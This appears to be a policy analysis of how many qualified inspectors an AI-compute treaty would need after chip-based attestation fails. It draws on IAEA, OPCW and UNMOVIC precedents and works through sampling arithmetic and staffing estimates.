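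Inspectors did regain some access. By late February 2026, they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Inspections stopped after the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28. After that, the agency visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and again in mid-September.

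The most serious loss concerns Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the attacks began. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms and based the rest on information from Iran and estimates from past operating records. Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that, under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. By November 2026, they had been unable to do so for about 17 months.

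Measuring the uranium again would be simple in principle. Rauf calculates that it would fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a meter long and 12 centimeters across. The agency still has its records from just before the attacks, including an accurate count of the tagged cylinders. Inspectors would find the cylinders, read the tags and measure the contents.

The cylinders are hard to find. As the attacks began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, but did not say what they were. Any cylinders that stayed in the bombed buildings may be under rubble, among unexploded munitions and toxic uranium compounds. Rauf adds that the strikes may have scattered some of the material, and that doubts about whether Iran's accounts are complete might persist even after inspectors return. If the totals fall short by a few kilograms, inspectors may find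 it very hard to tell whether the missing material was lost or stolen.

In the meantime the agency relies on satellite images. Early in 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. They gave the agency a reason to ask for a visit, but Iran did not grant the request.

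Inspectors had no earlier measurements at all from another site at Isfahan, a new enrichment plant that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. More than a year later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

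Iran says that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks, and it has raised concerns about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the agency's board on November 19 that no technical reason prevents access and that inspectors have long been ready to return. Iran's fear is understandable after two rounds of bombing, but it prevents verification just as a plain refusal would, and sending more inspectors would not help until Iran let them in.

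### The pandemic: instruments cover for inspectors

In the spring of 2020, the IAEA's equipment worked normally, but border closures and canceled flights kept its inspectors at home.

The IAEA chartered aircraft for inspectors for the first time, and the inspectors had to quarantine before they could start work. Its regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo helped because their staff were already closer to some of the sites. The agency postponed some less urgent work but kept up its most time-critical inspections. Where it had seals, cameras and remote links, they preserved the record between the visits it managed to make. It still drew its usual conclusions about states' nuclear material for the year.

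The OPCW suspended its inspections of industrial plants in March 2020 and completed far fewer than the 241 it had planned for the year. But it kept teams at the American plants that were destroying chemical weapons, where inspectors were already working for long periods.

The difference probably comes more from the design of the two systems than from effort. Nuclear inspections have deadlines based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Chemical industry inspections cover a small sample of a very large number of plants, so postponing one does little immediate harm. The OPCW also leaves no cameras in ordinary chemical plants to record what happens while inspectors are away. When its inspectors returned, they could read a plant's production records for the months they had missed, but they could not sample batches the plant had already sold.

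The nuclear experience is a reason to keep some inspectors and some independent instruments at large AI data centers all the time, so that either can substitute if the other is lost. Inspectors deployed only after attestation failed would depend on borders being open at that time.

### Why uranium can be checked late and computation cannot

Remeasurement worked when the material still existed, inspectors had an earlier record to compare it with, and they could get to it. Ukraine's reactor fuel met all three conditions once inspectors reached the plants. Inspectors have an earlier record of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and the material may still exist, but nobody outside Iran knows where it is. For centrifuges that Iran made after February 2021, inspectors have no reliable earlier record.

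As with centrifuges, inspectors can recount AI chips after a failure of any length if the chips were registered under a treaty from the start, because a chip that left the building will be missing from its rack. But a count at declared sites would not reveal unregistered chips.

Even with better records, counting the chips after a gap in monitoring would not show how they had been used during it. Making a bomb removes uranium from the place where inspectors expect to find it, but a forbidden training run leaves the chips in their racks. Six months could be long enough for a large run. Training Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model from the earlier bandwidth example, took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s has almost 44 million chip-hours in six months, which is roughly how long the IAEA waited to get into Zaporizhzhia.

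The trained model also persists, but a matching hash would show only that the declared file is still there. It would not reveal a copy or a second model on a hidden disk.

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes reconstructed what happened at a site before they had cameras there. *Arms Control & Verification* (1997), in the IAEA Bulletin, describes how they did this in North Korea in 1992. They analyzed the plutonium that the government showed them and the waste from producing it, found that the two did not match, and concluded that the government had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

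South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors then had to establish whether it had declared all its nuclear material. The government offered them access to any location they considered necessary. The inspectors examined detailed operating records, visited sites and measured the remaining stocks, and found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

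An honest AI developer could be just as open, sharing its checkpoints, training data and electricity bills in place of the operating records. But inspectors would have nothing equivalent to the uranium stocks or the plutonium waste to examine, so a developer who kept poor records could not make up for them by giving inspectors access.

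## How many inspectors a surge would need

The number of inspectors needed depends mostly on what they are there to find out. Checking that the servers at 50 very large data centers are present and unaltered might take about 600 inspector-days, where an inspector-day is one inspector working on site for one day. Watching what the operators do with those servers would take about 600 inspectors on site every day. Both figures are calculations, and some of the assumptions behind them are little better than guesses.

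### Checking a random sample

A site with 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. The owner may have tampered with or removed some of them. Inspectors check servers at random and want a 95 percent chance (the detection probability) of finding at least one bad server if a given number are bad.

Let N be the number of servers, d the number of bad ones, n the number that inspectors check, and β the chance they accept of missing every bad one, here 0.05. They miss them all only if each bad server falls outside the sample. For the first bad server, the chance of that is 1 − n/N. For the second it is 1 − n/(N − 1), because one place outside the sample is already taken, and so on down to 1 − n/(N − d + 1). Multiplying these together gives the exact chance of missing them all. The denominators hardly differ, so it is simpler to replace each with their average, N − (d − 1)/2:

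β ≈ (1 − n / (N − (d − 1)/2))^d

Solving for n gives the size of the sample:

n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2)(1 − β^(1/d))

With 125 bad servers, the first bracket is 12,438 and the second is about 0.0237, so inspectors need to check 295 servers.

| Bad servers | Chips in them | Servers to check | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1,000 | 295 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 80 | 3,235 | 26% |
| 1 | 8 | 11,875 | 95% |

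When a small share of the servers is bad, dividing three by that share gives the approximate number of checks inspectors need. If 1 percent are bad, they need about 300 checks, because the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 0.05. The size of the site hardly matters as long as the bad share stays the same. A site ten times as large, with ten times as many bad servers, needs 298 checks instead of 295. But finding one bad server among 12,500 means checking nearly all of them.

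### How small a violation is worth finding

The choice of d therefore matters more than anything else in the formula. Nuclear inspectors base theirs on what the IAEA Bulletin calls a significant quantity, the amount of material a state would need to make a bomb. States have not agreed on an equivalent for AI chips, but training Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million chip-hours. A thousand chips of the same kind would need three and a half years to repeat that training, and the 80 chips in ten servers would need 44 years. For a limit on training runs of that size, looking for ten bad servers at a single site seems excessive.

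A state could take a few servers from each of many sites, though. If it has 25 of these data centers and removes ten servers from each, it gets 2,000 chips. Inspectors who check only 295 servers per site have about a 21 percent chance of detecting the missing servers at any given site, but the state's chance of avoiding detection at every one of the 25 sites is about 0.3 percent. The smaller sample is therefore good enough after all, provided that inspectors apply it everywhere and the state cannot move servers between visits.

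Inspectors could go further and set d for a whole state. About 750 checks, or 30 per site, are enough to test whether 10,000 chips are missing across those 25 sites. A team of two that spends ten minutes on each server could finish a site in five hours. 50 sites would take 100 inspector-days if each team has a full day per site.

A sample this small establishes less about any particular building, and inspectors would also have to resolve innocent anomalies. If one server in a thousand is away for repair with incorrect paperwork (an invented but plausible figure), 14,750 checks across 50 sites would find about 15 such cases. Inspectors would have to trace each one while the host's explanation could still be checked.

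### From servers to inspector-days

A team of two that spends ten minutes on each server can inspect 48 servers in an eight-hour day. One site then takes about 12 inspector-days if the inspectors are looking for 125 bad servers, and about 135 if they are looking for ten. Fifty sites take about 615 and 6,740 inspector-days, respectively.

The ten minutes is the weakest assumption. Reading a serial number takes less time than that, while shutting a server down, opening it and comparing its boards with a reference photograph could easily take an hour. An hour per server would raise the totals to about 3,700 and 40,400 inspector-days. The other assumptions matter less:

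- A detection probability of 99 percent instead of 95 raises the sample of 295 to 450. Settling for 80 percent cuts it to 159.
- If inspectors recognize a tampered server only half the time, they need roughly twice as many checks. When only one server is bad, even checking every server gives them no better than an even chance.
- With four chips per server instead of eight, there are twice as many servers, but the same 1,000 chips are also spread over twice as many, so the sample stays at about 296.

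The totals also leave out every task except the sampling. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, lists other tasks for the same visit. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, look for chips in areas that supposedly have none, and watch the exits to stop anyone from moving equipment out to avoid inspection. Three teams could check 295 servers in about two days. Guarding four exits day and night for those two days would take another 24 inspector-days, twice as many as the sampling. That would bring the total for 50 sites to about 1,800 inspector-days.

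That is still modest by nuclear standards. According to an IAEA publication quoted by Baker, the yearly inventory at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or as many as 140 inspector-days.

### Why sampling cannot find a forbidden computation

All of this arithmetic applies only if a violation leaves something wrong with a server. A forbidden training run might leave nothing wrong, in which case d is zero and inspectors could check every machine in the building without detecting the violation.

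Inspectors can test computation by sampling only where they have trustworthy records to sample, as in the proposals for re-execution. The same formula then gives the number of checks. Without such records, inspectors have to watch the site while the work goes on.

### Watching a data center around the clock

A week has 168 hours and a full-time inspector works about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people. Leave, illness, training and handovers raise that to about five. Longer shifts don't reduce this number, because each person then works fewer days.

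If each site needs four posts, with five people per post, 50 sites need 1,000 people, or 20 per site. One post would be at the equipment gate, one where the network cables leave the building and one at the electricity meters, and the fourth would move around the server halls. Two posts per site would reduce the total to 500 people, and one would reduce it to 250.

Thirty American inspectors lived at Votkinsk to watch a single missile factory, so 20 per data center may be too few. At the Votkinsk rate, 50 sites would need 1,500 inspectors. The task at Votkinsk was also simpler, because a banned missile had to leave through the gate in something large enough to hold it, while a trained model can be carried out on a pocket-sized disk.

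Smaller missions are demanding too. To keep its people at Ukraine's nuclear plants through 2024, the IAEA completed 86 staff rotations.

Watching also has no fixed end date. Staffing four posts in three shifts takes 12 inspector-days per site each day, or 600 across all 50 sites. If replacement chips take at least two years to develop, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, the temporary increase would require at least 438,000 inspector-days before the first new chip was installed.

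The IAEA avoids this burden by using instruments for most of its monitoring. At the end of 2024 it had 1,359 cameras operating or ready to use at 231 facilities. Replacing each camera with a person around the clock would take about 6,800 people. Cameras can also watch a data center gate or a cable duct, and after a break in attestation they would probably save more labor than any improvement in sampling. They are less useful for monitoring computation, because they can't see what a chip is computing.

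### Measured against existing inspectorates

The IAEA's safeguards department has about 870 people, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field. According to the IAEA's summary for 2023, they spent 14,302 days in the field that year on 3,136 verifications, an average of about four and a half days per verification and 52 days per inspector. The count of days may include some travel and rest, so it probably overstates the agency's inspector-days a little.

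| Task at 50 data centers | Inspector-days | Compared with the IAEA's field days in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Check about 30 servers per site | 100 | Under 1% |
| Check 295 servers per site | 615 | 4% |
| Check 3,235 servers per site | 6,740 | 47% |
| Check 11,875 servers per site | 24,740 | 173% |
| Staff four posts per site for 30 days | 18,000 | 126% |
| Staff four posts per site for a year | 219,000 | 15 times |

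At 20 people per site, the OPCW's field staff of about 100 could watch five data centers if they gave up all their chemical work. The IAEA's inspectors could watch 13.

These comparisons are only about scale. Few people want nuclear inspectors to do this work, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against giving it to the IAEA. They instead propose a new organization whose dealings with industry would be modeled on the OPCW's.

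A force of 1,000 inspectors would cost about €620 million a year at the IAEA's budgeted rate for 2026, more than the agency's entire regular budget of €442.1 million. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) assigns €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, 39 percent of the agency's operational budget. That comes to roughly €620,000 per inspector, which also covers laboratories, analysts, cameras and the rest of the department.

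At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, the 5 million chips at these 50 sites would cost $150 billion. A year of continuous inspection would add about half a percent to that, so states that can afford such data centers can also afford the inspectors. Finding 1,000 qualified people at short notice is harder.

### Baker's estimate, redone for 2026

In 2023, Baker made three comparisons between the costs of inspecting AI chips and the costs states already accept for nuclear inspection. Baker found that the costs for AI chips would be lower or "roughly similar", meaning less than ten times as large.

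The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and presumably far fewer held advanced AI chips. An inspectorate that made as many inspections as the IAEA could therefore visit each large data center several times a year.

The second was the number of items that inspectors examine. Baker put the IAEA's total at about 165,000 a year, counting 25,000 seals and an assumed 140,000 items in plant inventories. For AI, Baker assumed that a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that the world has 2.5 billion chips a violator could use, a deliberately enormous number. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation. Baker's formula treats each check as an independent draw, so inspectors could pick the same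 chip twice, but at this scale its results differ negligibly from those of the formula above.

The third comparison was the cost of interrupting work, as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year). Baker estimated 0.002 percent for nuclear inspection, assuming that the average plant loses two days a year, and 0.006 percent for AI, assuming that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day and that AI chips account for the whole world economy.

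#### More data centers, fewer chips than Baker assumed

The margin in the first comparison has narrowed. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States, though some are not finished buildings and many may be too small to matter. The IAEA is making about as many inspections as before, with nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025 according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That would allow almost four visits a year to each of the 775 projects, or about two assuming American sites bring the total to 1,500. The comparison still holds for routine visits spread over a year, but a surge would have to reach every important site within weeks.

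Current numbers look better than Baker's on the second measure. There is no official count of AI chips, but this calculation assumes 20 million high-end chips, given NVIDIA's estimated 4 million shipments in 2023. If a violation requires 10,000 of them for a year, inspectors need to examine only about 4,600 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. The IAEA verified more than five times as many seals in 2025. Even if there were 50 million chips, inspectors would need to examine only about 11,500 a year.

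A violator in a hurry could use 120,000 chips for a month instead. Inspectors would then have to draw a fresh sample every month, but each could be about a twelfth of the size. They would check almost the same number of chips per year but make more trips to each site.

The violation that inspectors have to catch may also shrink. Ten thousand chips for a year is almost three times the computation that went into Llama 3.1 405B. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If an agreement lowers its limit to keep up, the number of chips to examine rises in proportion:

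- 10,000 chips for a year: about 4,600 examinations a year
- 1,000 chips for a year: about 46,000
- 100 chips for a year: about 460,000

Moving from the first line to the last would take about four years at the slowest of those rates and just over one year at the fastest. At the speed assumed earlier for servers, 460,000 examinations would take about 19,000 inspector-days, more than the IAEA spent in the field in 2023.

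The third figure, 0.006 percent, doesn't depend on the number of chips in the world, but a surge would concentrate the disruption in a few days. If each check idles 100 chips, as Baker assumes, checking 295 servers would stop 29,500 of a site's 100,000 chips for a day. The loss would equal about seven hours of the whole site's output, which an owner would certainly notice but could probably tolerate.

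#### Why the estimate came out favorable

The result depends largely on sampling, because large violations involve many chips and a small random sample can find a common problem. It also depends on measuring cost against the world economy, which is very large compared with any inspectorate, and on tolerating up to ten times the burden of nuclear inspection. Ten times the IAEA's core inspectors would be 2,750 people, which may be feasible with a decade of preparation but is not feasible in a month.

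The more serious difficulty for a surge is that Baker's estimate covers inspections that support verification by the chips themselves. Inspectors would confirm that each sampled chip was present and that nobody had tampered with its monitoring features, and the chips would provide the evidence of how their owners used them. After attestation fails, an inspector can still examine as many chips per day but learns much less from each. Baker's estimate is a reasonable guide to the cost of checking hardware, but it doesn't include the people needed to monitor computation. Baker also warned that the approximations were extremely rough.

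### A few large sites or many small ones

According to Barnett, the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. How much this reduces the number of inspectors needed depends on the task.

If the same 5 million chips were spread across 500 sites of 10,000 instead of 50 sites of 100,000, inspectors would need only 29 checks per site to detect the presence of 1,000 bad chips, because these would make up a tenth of the chips there. Sampling all 500 sites would take about 600 inspector-days, almost the same as before. But each visit would take a team of two a full day, so the practical total would be nearer 1,000 inspector-days, with ten times as many journeys.

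Continuous presence would be much harder to staff. Four posts at each of 500 sites would need 10,000 people, and even a single post at each would need 2,500. A small building has fewer halls to patrol, but inspectors still have to watch its gate, electricity supply and network connection around the clock.

How concentrated chips are depends partly on the treaty. The plan Barnett describes would move every cluster of chips above a certain size into monitored data centers and send new chips only to those centers. Without such a rule, Barnett expects chips to spread, at least in absolute numbers, and a small fraction of a growing stock can still be enough for a secret training run.

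The number of inspectors needed depends as much on what the agreement prohibits as on where the chips are. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, which limits where it could happen. Running the finished model may take only a few GPUs in a single cluster. If the agreement prohibits using certain models as well as training them, the sites to inspect would include ordinary server rooms, and no plausible number of inspectors could guard all of them.

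### How much of a standing force could leave its routine work

Nuclear inspectors have less time to spare than their average of 52 field days a year may suggest. They spend most of their other working days planning visits, traveling, checking a state's reports against the measurements and writing up the results. Some field dates are also hard to move. Inventories at nuclear plants tend to require a shutdown, for instance, and an operator who has stopped the plant for ten days will not want to wait while inspectors attend to an emergency elsewhere.

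The IAEA has little spare capacity. It says in its budget that it is already applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material, yet member states approved no budget increase for 2026, even for inflation. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, quotes Massimo Aparo, the head of the agency's safeguards department, describing a working environment that is more financially strained than ever. In May 2026 the EU noted that states had still not paid €124.2 million of their contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total. The agency also gains new inspectors slowly, with only 11 taking its introductory course in 2024.

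Suppose an AI inspectorate had 275 inspectors and could release a quarter of them, about 69 people, for a surge. They would finish the 615 inspector-days of sampling in nine working days, but the 6,740 inspector-days would take almost five months. They could staff only three sites with four round-the-clock posts each.

Under the same assumption, an inspectorate using a quarter of its people would need a permanent staff of about 250 inspectors to finish the smaller sample within ten working days, and 2,700 to finish the larger one. It would need 4,000 to watch 50 sites continuously. Parliaments rarely pay for thousands of people to wait for a failure that may never happen, so a treaty that relies on continuous watching would probably have to borrow most of its inspectors from elsewhere.

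An AI inspectorate would have an advantage over a nuclear agency that suddenly had to send people to an unfamiliar country, because its inspectors would already be making routine visits to the data centers that needed a surge. An inspector sent to replace a camera battery could start checking servers the same day. The quarter might then rise to a half or more for a few weeks. But the routine work includes servicing the cameras and seals that keep the hardware record unbroken. If inspectors neglect the cameras and seals for long, they will have to recount chips they had already verified.

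## Where qualified inspectors would come from

Some of the people borrowed for an inspection surge would be easy to find and others would be very scarce, depending on the task. Only a few tasks need someone who has trained a large AI model.

| Task | Who could do it | Likely supply |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips, fit seals, service cameras | Technicians | Large |
| Trace cables, confirm bandwidth caps | Data-center network engineers | Fairly large |
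| Read meters, look for hidden power supplies | Electrical engineers | Fairly large |
| Look for tampering in servers and firmware | Hardware security specialists | Small |
| Judge code and workloads, run re-execution | People who have trained large models | Very small |
| Interview staff | Investigators, with an AI engineer beside them | Moderate |
| Lead the team and deal with the host | Inspectors from other treaties | Small |

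The entries in the supply column are judgments, since nobody has yet recruited such a team. The OPCW divides its inspectors in a similar way, into analytical chemists, chemical production technologists, munitions specialists, and health and safety specialists.

With that division of labor, the force could need quite few workload experts, the scarcest group. Three of the four posts suggested earlier for each data center, those at the gate, the cables and the meters, need ordinary technical skills. Staffing 50 sites with one workload expert each, working only in the daytime, would take about 60 people, including cover for leave. The other 940 or so members of a 1,000-person force could come from much larger professions.

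### Pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and estimate that senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The agencies' job advertisements support the first range for ordinary inspectors. The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, which closed in February 2026, lists estimated pay of $8,727 a month, or about $105,000 a year. The IAEA's *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* lists a starting salary of $71,335 plus a variable adjustment of $35,382, about $107,000 in total. Senior inspectors earn more than the range suggests. The IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)* offers about $157,000. The IAEA's base salary is tax-free, and the agency helps with rent and school fees, so the real gap between inspectors' and AI engineers' pay is somewhat narrower than it looks. The range for AI engineers is an estimate that isn't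 based on a public pay scale, but even its lower end is almost five times an ordinary inspector's pay.

The pay gap matters mainly for the 60 workload experts. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $60 million, less than a tenth of the €620 million a year estimated earlier for the whole force. Pay rules are a bigger problem than the money, because the IAEA belongs to a common UN system with fixed pay grades. An AI inspectorate would need permission to pay a few specialists about ten times as much as the colleagues they travel with.

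### The seven-year limit

The OPCW describes itself as a "non-career organisation" and normally limits professional staff to seven years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that the limit depletes the agency's expertise, and the OPCW's own documents largely support this view. According to its *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, reached the limit in 2023. Because of the pandemic, many of the junior colleagues they left behind had less field experience than usual.

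The OPCW's member states have loosened its seven-year limit on inspectors' service several times. The agency may rehire former inspectors for up to three years, as long as they fill no more than a fifth of inspector posts. A decision by the OPCW (2025) also lets up to 20 former staff at a time return for a second seven-year term. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the director-general credited rehired inspectors with a noticeable improvement in the agency's work, but still found it hard to keep the right mix of specialties. The IAEA also normally limits inspectors' tours to seven years, according to its 2024 job advertisement, *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P3)*.

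A seven-year limit on service would harm an AI inspectorate most by removing team leaders, whose skill is inspection itself. Losing workload experts might do little harm, because their knowledge of training methods would date from when they left industry seven years earlier. The limit would also create a reserve of trained former inspectors. An inspectorate of 280 would release 40 people a year, so after some years of operation the reserve would include 200 people who had left within the previous five years. The agency would have to keep in touch with them and refresh their training.

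### How long it takes to produce an inspector

The IAEA advertised for inspectors on April 23, 2025, and closed applications on June 11. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), successful candidates would start a six-month training program in March 2026, so they would finish training about 16 months after the advertisement. Candidates need at least five years of relevant experience and a satisfactory medical report, and may face background checks. The agency's governing board must also approve their assignment.

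The OPCW's 2026 recruitment allowed almost six months between the application deadline and the first day of work, and training comes after that. In the year to July 2025, 11 new OPCW inspectors completed their training and certification. The IAEA's introductory course also had 11 new inspectors in 2024. At a combined rate of 22 a year, the two agencies would take about 45 years to train 1,000 inspectors. Their intake reflects their budgets and vacancies, so they could probably train many more if states paid for it.

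Sixteen months is too slow for a surge, because if replacement chips were ready in two years, inspectors recruited after the break would miss the first two-thirds of that period. A treaty organization could cut much of the delay by shortening the wait before training, which for IAEA candidates is about nine months from the application deadline to the start of the course. It could also recruit network engineers who already work in data centers, since they would need to learn inspection procedure but not the technology.

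The experience requirement would be harder to copy. Anyone with five years of experience training large models by the end of 2026 must have started by the end of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few people did this work.

### Iraq, 2002–03

The UN assembled an inspection force for Iraq much faster. Its earlier inspectors had left in December 1998. A year later the Security Council created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) to look for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA covered nuclear weapons. Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until almost three years after that.

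UNMOVIC spent that time training people it might need. According to its *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), by the end of May 2002 it had held five basic courses, each a month long, and had a roster of about 230 experts from 44 countries, in addition to 58 professional staff at headquarters. More than 80 people on the roster had also taken specialist courses. By November the roster had grown to 267, including support staff.

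The build-up then went quickly:

- **November 8, 2002:** The Security Council adopted a resolution giving inspectors stronger powers.
- **November 25:** The first 11 UNMOVIC inspectors arrived, all from headquarters, as UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) records.
- **November 27:** Inspections began.
- **December 10:** The two agencies had 70 inspectors in the country, according to the IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2002).
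- **Late December:** They had 105, of whom 99 were from UNMOVIC, according to the IAEA.

UNMOVIC got 100 inspectors into the field about seven weeks after the resolution. It trained another 59 people in a three-week course in January and February, while inspections were under way.

In just under 16 weeks, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNMOVIC gave no notice of its visits and nearly always got in promptly. Fifty data centers would be a modest number for a force of that size if each visit were short.

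#### What the inspectors had concluded

UNMOVIC found no banned activity from the four years without inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. It did find that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, and it ordered the missile's destruction.

The older questions were harder to resolve. Iraq had said for years that it had destroyed its banned weapons, but it had never fully accounted for them, and the list of unresolved issues was no shorter when inspections ended. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) attributes most of these gaps to a lack of documents, testimony or physical evidence. The commission asked 28 people for interviews without Iraqi observers, and at first none agreed.

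Inspections continued until March 17, 2003. Blix (2003) told the council in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that the UN withdrew its international staff the next day and that the war began on March 19. The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the inspectors, a force assembled in weeks, had not overlooked any. But without records or remains, they could not prove that Iraq had destroyed weapons, and more inspectors would have faced the same difficulty.

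#### What it would take to copy the roster

UNMOVIC had 2.7 people on its roster for each inspector in Iraq at the end of December. At that ratio, a surge of 1,000 inspectors would need a roster of 2,700, which would take 50 basic courses of 54 people each to train. The requirement may be lower, because UNMOVIC did not necessarily call everyone who was available.

It also needed many support staff. At the end of February 2003, only 84 of its 202 staff in Iraq were inspectors. At the same ratio, a surge of 1,000 inspectors would need about 1,400 support staff, although teams at data centers near large cities would need fewer helicopters and field medics.

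The missile finding suggests how to use the scarcest experts. After UNMOVIC's own staff assessed the missiles, experts from six countries met for two days at UN headquarters in New York to give a second opinion. A small panel of AI engineers could likewise review the difficult cases from many data centers without visiting them, if the hosts allowed the evidence to leave the site.

UNMOVIC's work in Iraq is good evidence that a trained roster of inspectors can deploy within weeks, but weaker evidence that an AI inspectorate could recruit enough people for one. Iraq was a single country under threat of invasion, and UNMOVIC did not have to outbid AI companies for the chemists, biologists and missile engineers it recruited.

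### Who could be on the roster

The table compares five possible sources of inspectors. Its entries are judgments, and the speeds assume that people have agreed to serve and learned the procedures before a check fails.

| Source | Speed | Competence | Conflict of interest | Host's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI security institutes | Days to weeks | Good at testing models, less used to cables and hardware | Work for one government, and often rely on companies for access | They are a foreign state's officials |
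| Seconded national experts | Weeks | Can cover every skill, but quality varies | Their own government pays them | They may report home |
| Company engineers | Weeks, if employers release them | Best on workloads and networks | Employed by the inspected company or a rival | They may take secrets to a competitor |
| Academics | Weeks, outside teaching terms | Good on hardware security, but few have trained the largest models | Research money from AI companies | They may publish what they learn |
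| Retired inspectors and engineers | Weeks | Strong on procedure, with aging technical knowledge | Shares in a former employer | Few, apart from nationality |

The institutes that several governments have set up to test AI models for dangerous abilities could supply the first inspectors, because their staff already work together. But the institutes are small, and a government that sent its best people abroad would not have them at home.

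Private auditors are another possible source. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of independent experts who would check AI companies' safety claims with access to confidential information. It also recommends a public accreditation scheme, which would give an inspectorate a list of auditors to recruit from. But it rates the best current practice at only the lowest of its four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible, and inspectors sent to a state suspected of cheating would need close to that level of assurance.

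#### Independence and current knowledge

Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing. This makes sense for an engineer who might otherwise inspect a former employer and return to work there a few months later. However, Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a two-year wait could make much of an engineer's useful knowledge out of date. A shorter wait, combined with a ban on inspecting former employers and their direct competitors, might be a reasonable compromise, but there are so few frontier developers that the ban could leave an engineer with hardly any sites to inspect.

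Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists the conditions that make the OPCW's findings credible. Staff must be competent, come from as wide a range of countries as possible and take no instructions from any government. An expert on loan from a ministry can easily fail the last condition. To address this, UNMOVIC hired its inspectors as UN staff, whatever their previous jobs, though a contract could not guarantee their loyalty.

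An agreement between only two states would probably draw its inspectors from those states, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties do this 95 percent of the time. Each government could send engineers from its own companies on full pay, which would solve the salary problem. But this would also put a rival's best engineers inside the host's data centers, where they could learn a great deal just by looking around.

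Former nuclear and chemical inspectors would be most useful as team leaders. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and that people working on AI verification need the experience of those who have dealt with them. OPCW training in the year to July 2025 included courses in investigative interviewing and diplomatic negotiation. Engineers who have never had to argue with a host official over access could learn from these former inspectors during the first visits.

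### Host states can reject inspectors

In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the core group of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors for the country. The IAEA condemned the step as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it. In Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023), the agency's head called it a "very serious blow". A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors from the team, which already had no Americans or Britons.

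Inspections continued after the step, but without people whom the IAEA credited with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". A state can therefore weaken an inspection without refusing entry or reducing the number of visits.

This would be especially damaging to the supply of workload experts. Many of the people who have trained the largest models are American or Chinese, or have worked for American or Chinese companies. If each state rejected the other's nationals and anyone who had worked for the other's companies, few of the 60 might remain, while the technicians would be easy to replace. The host could have a genuine reason for refusing, since an engineer who reads a competitor's training code cannot forget it, and a promise of confidentiality is hard to enforce once the engineer has gone home.

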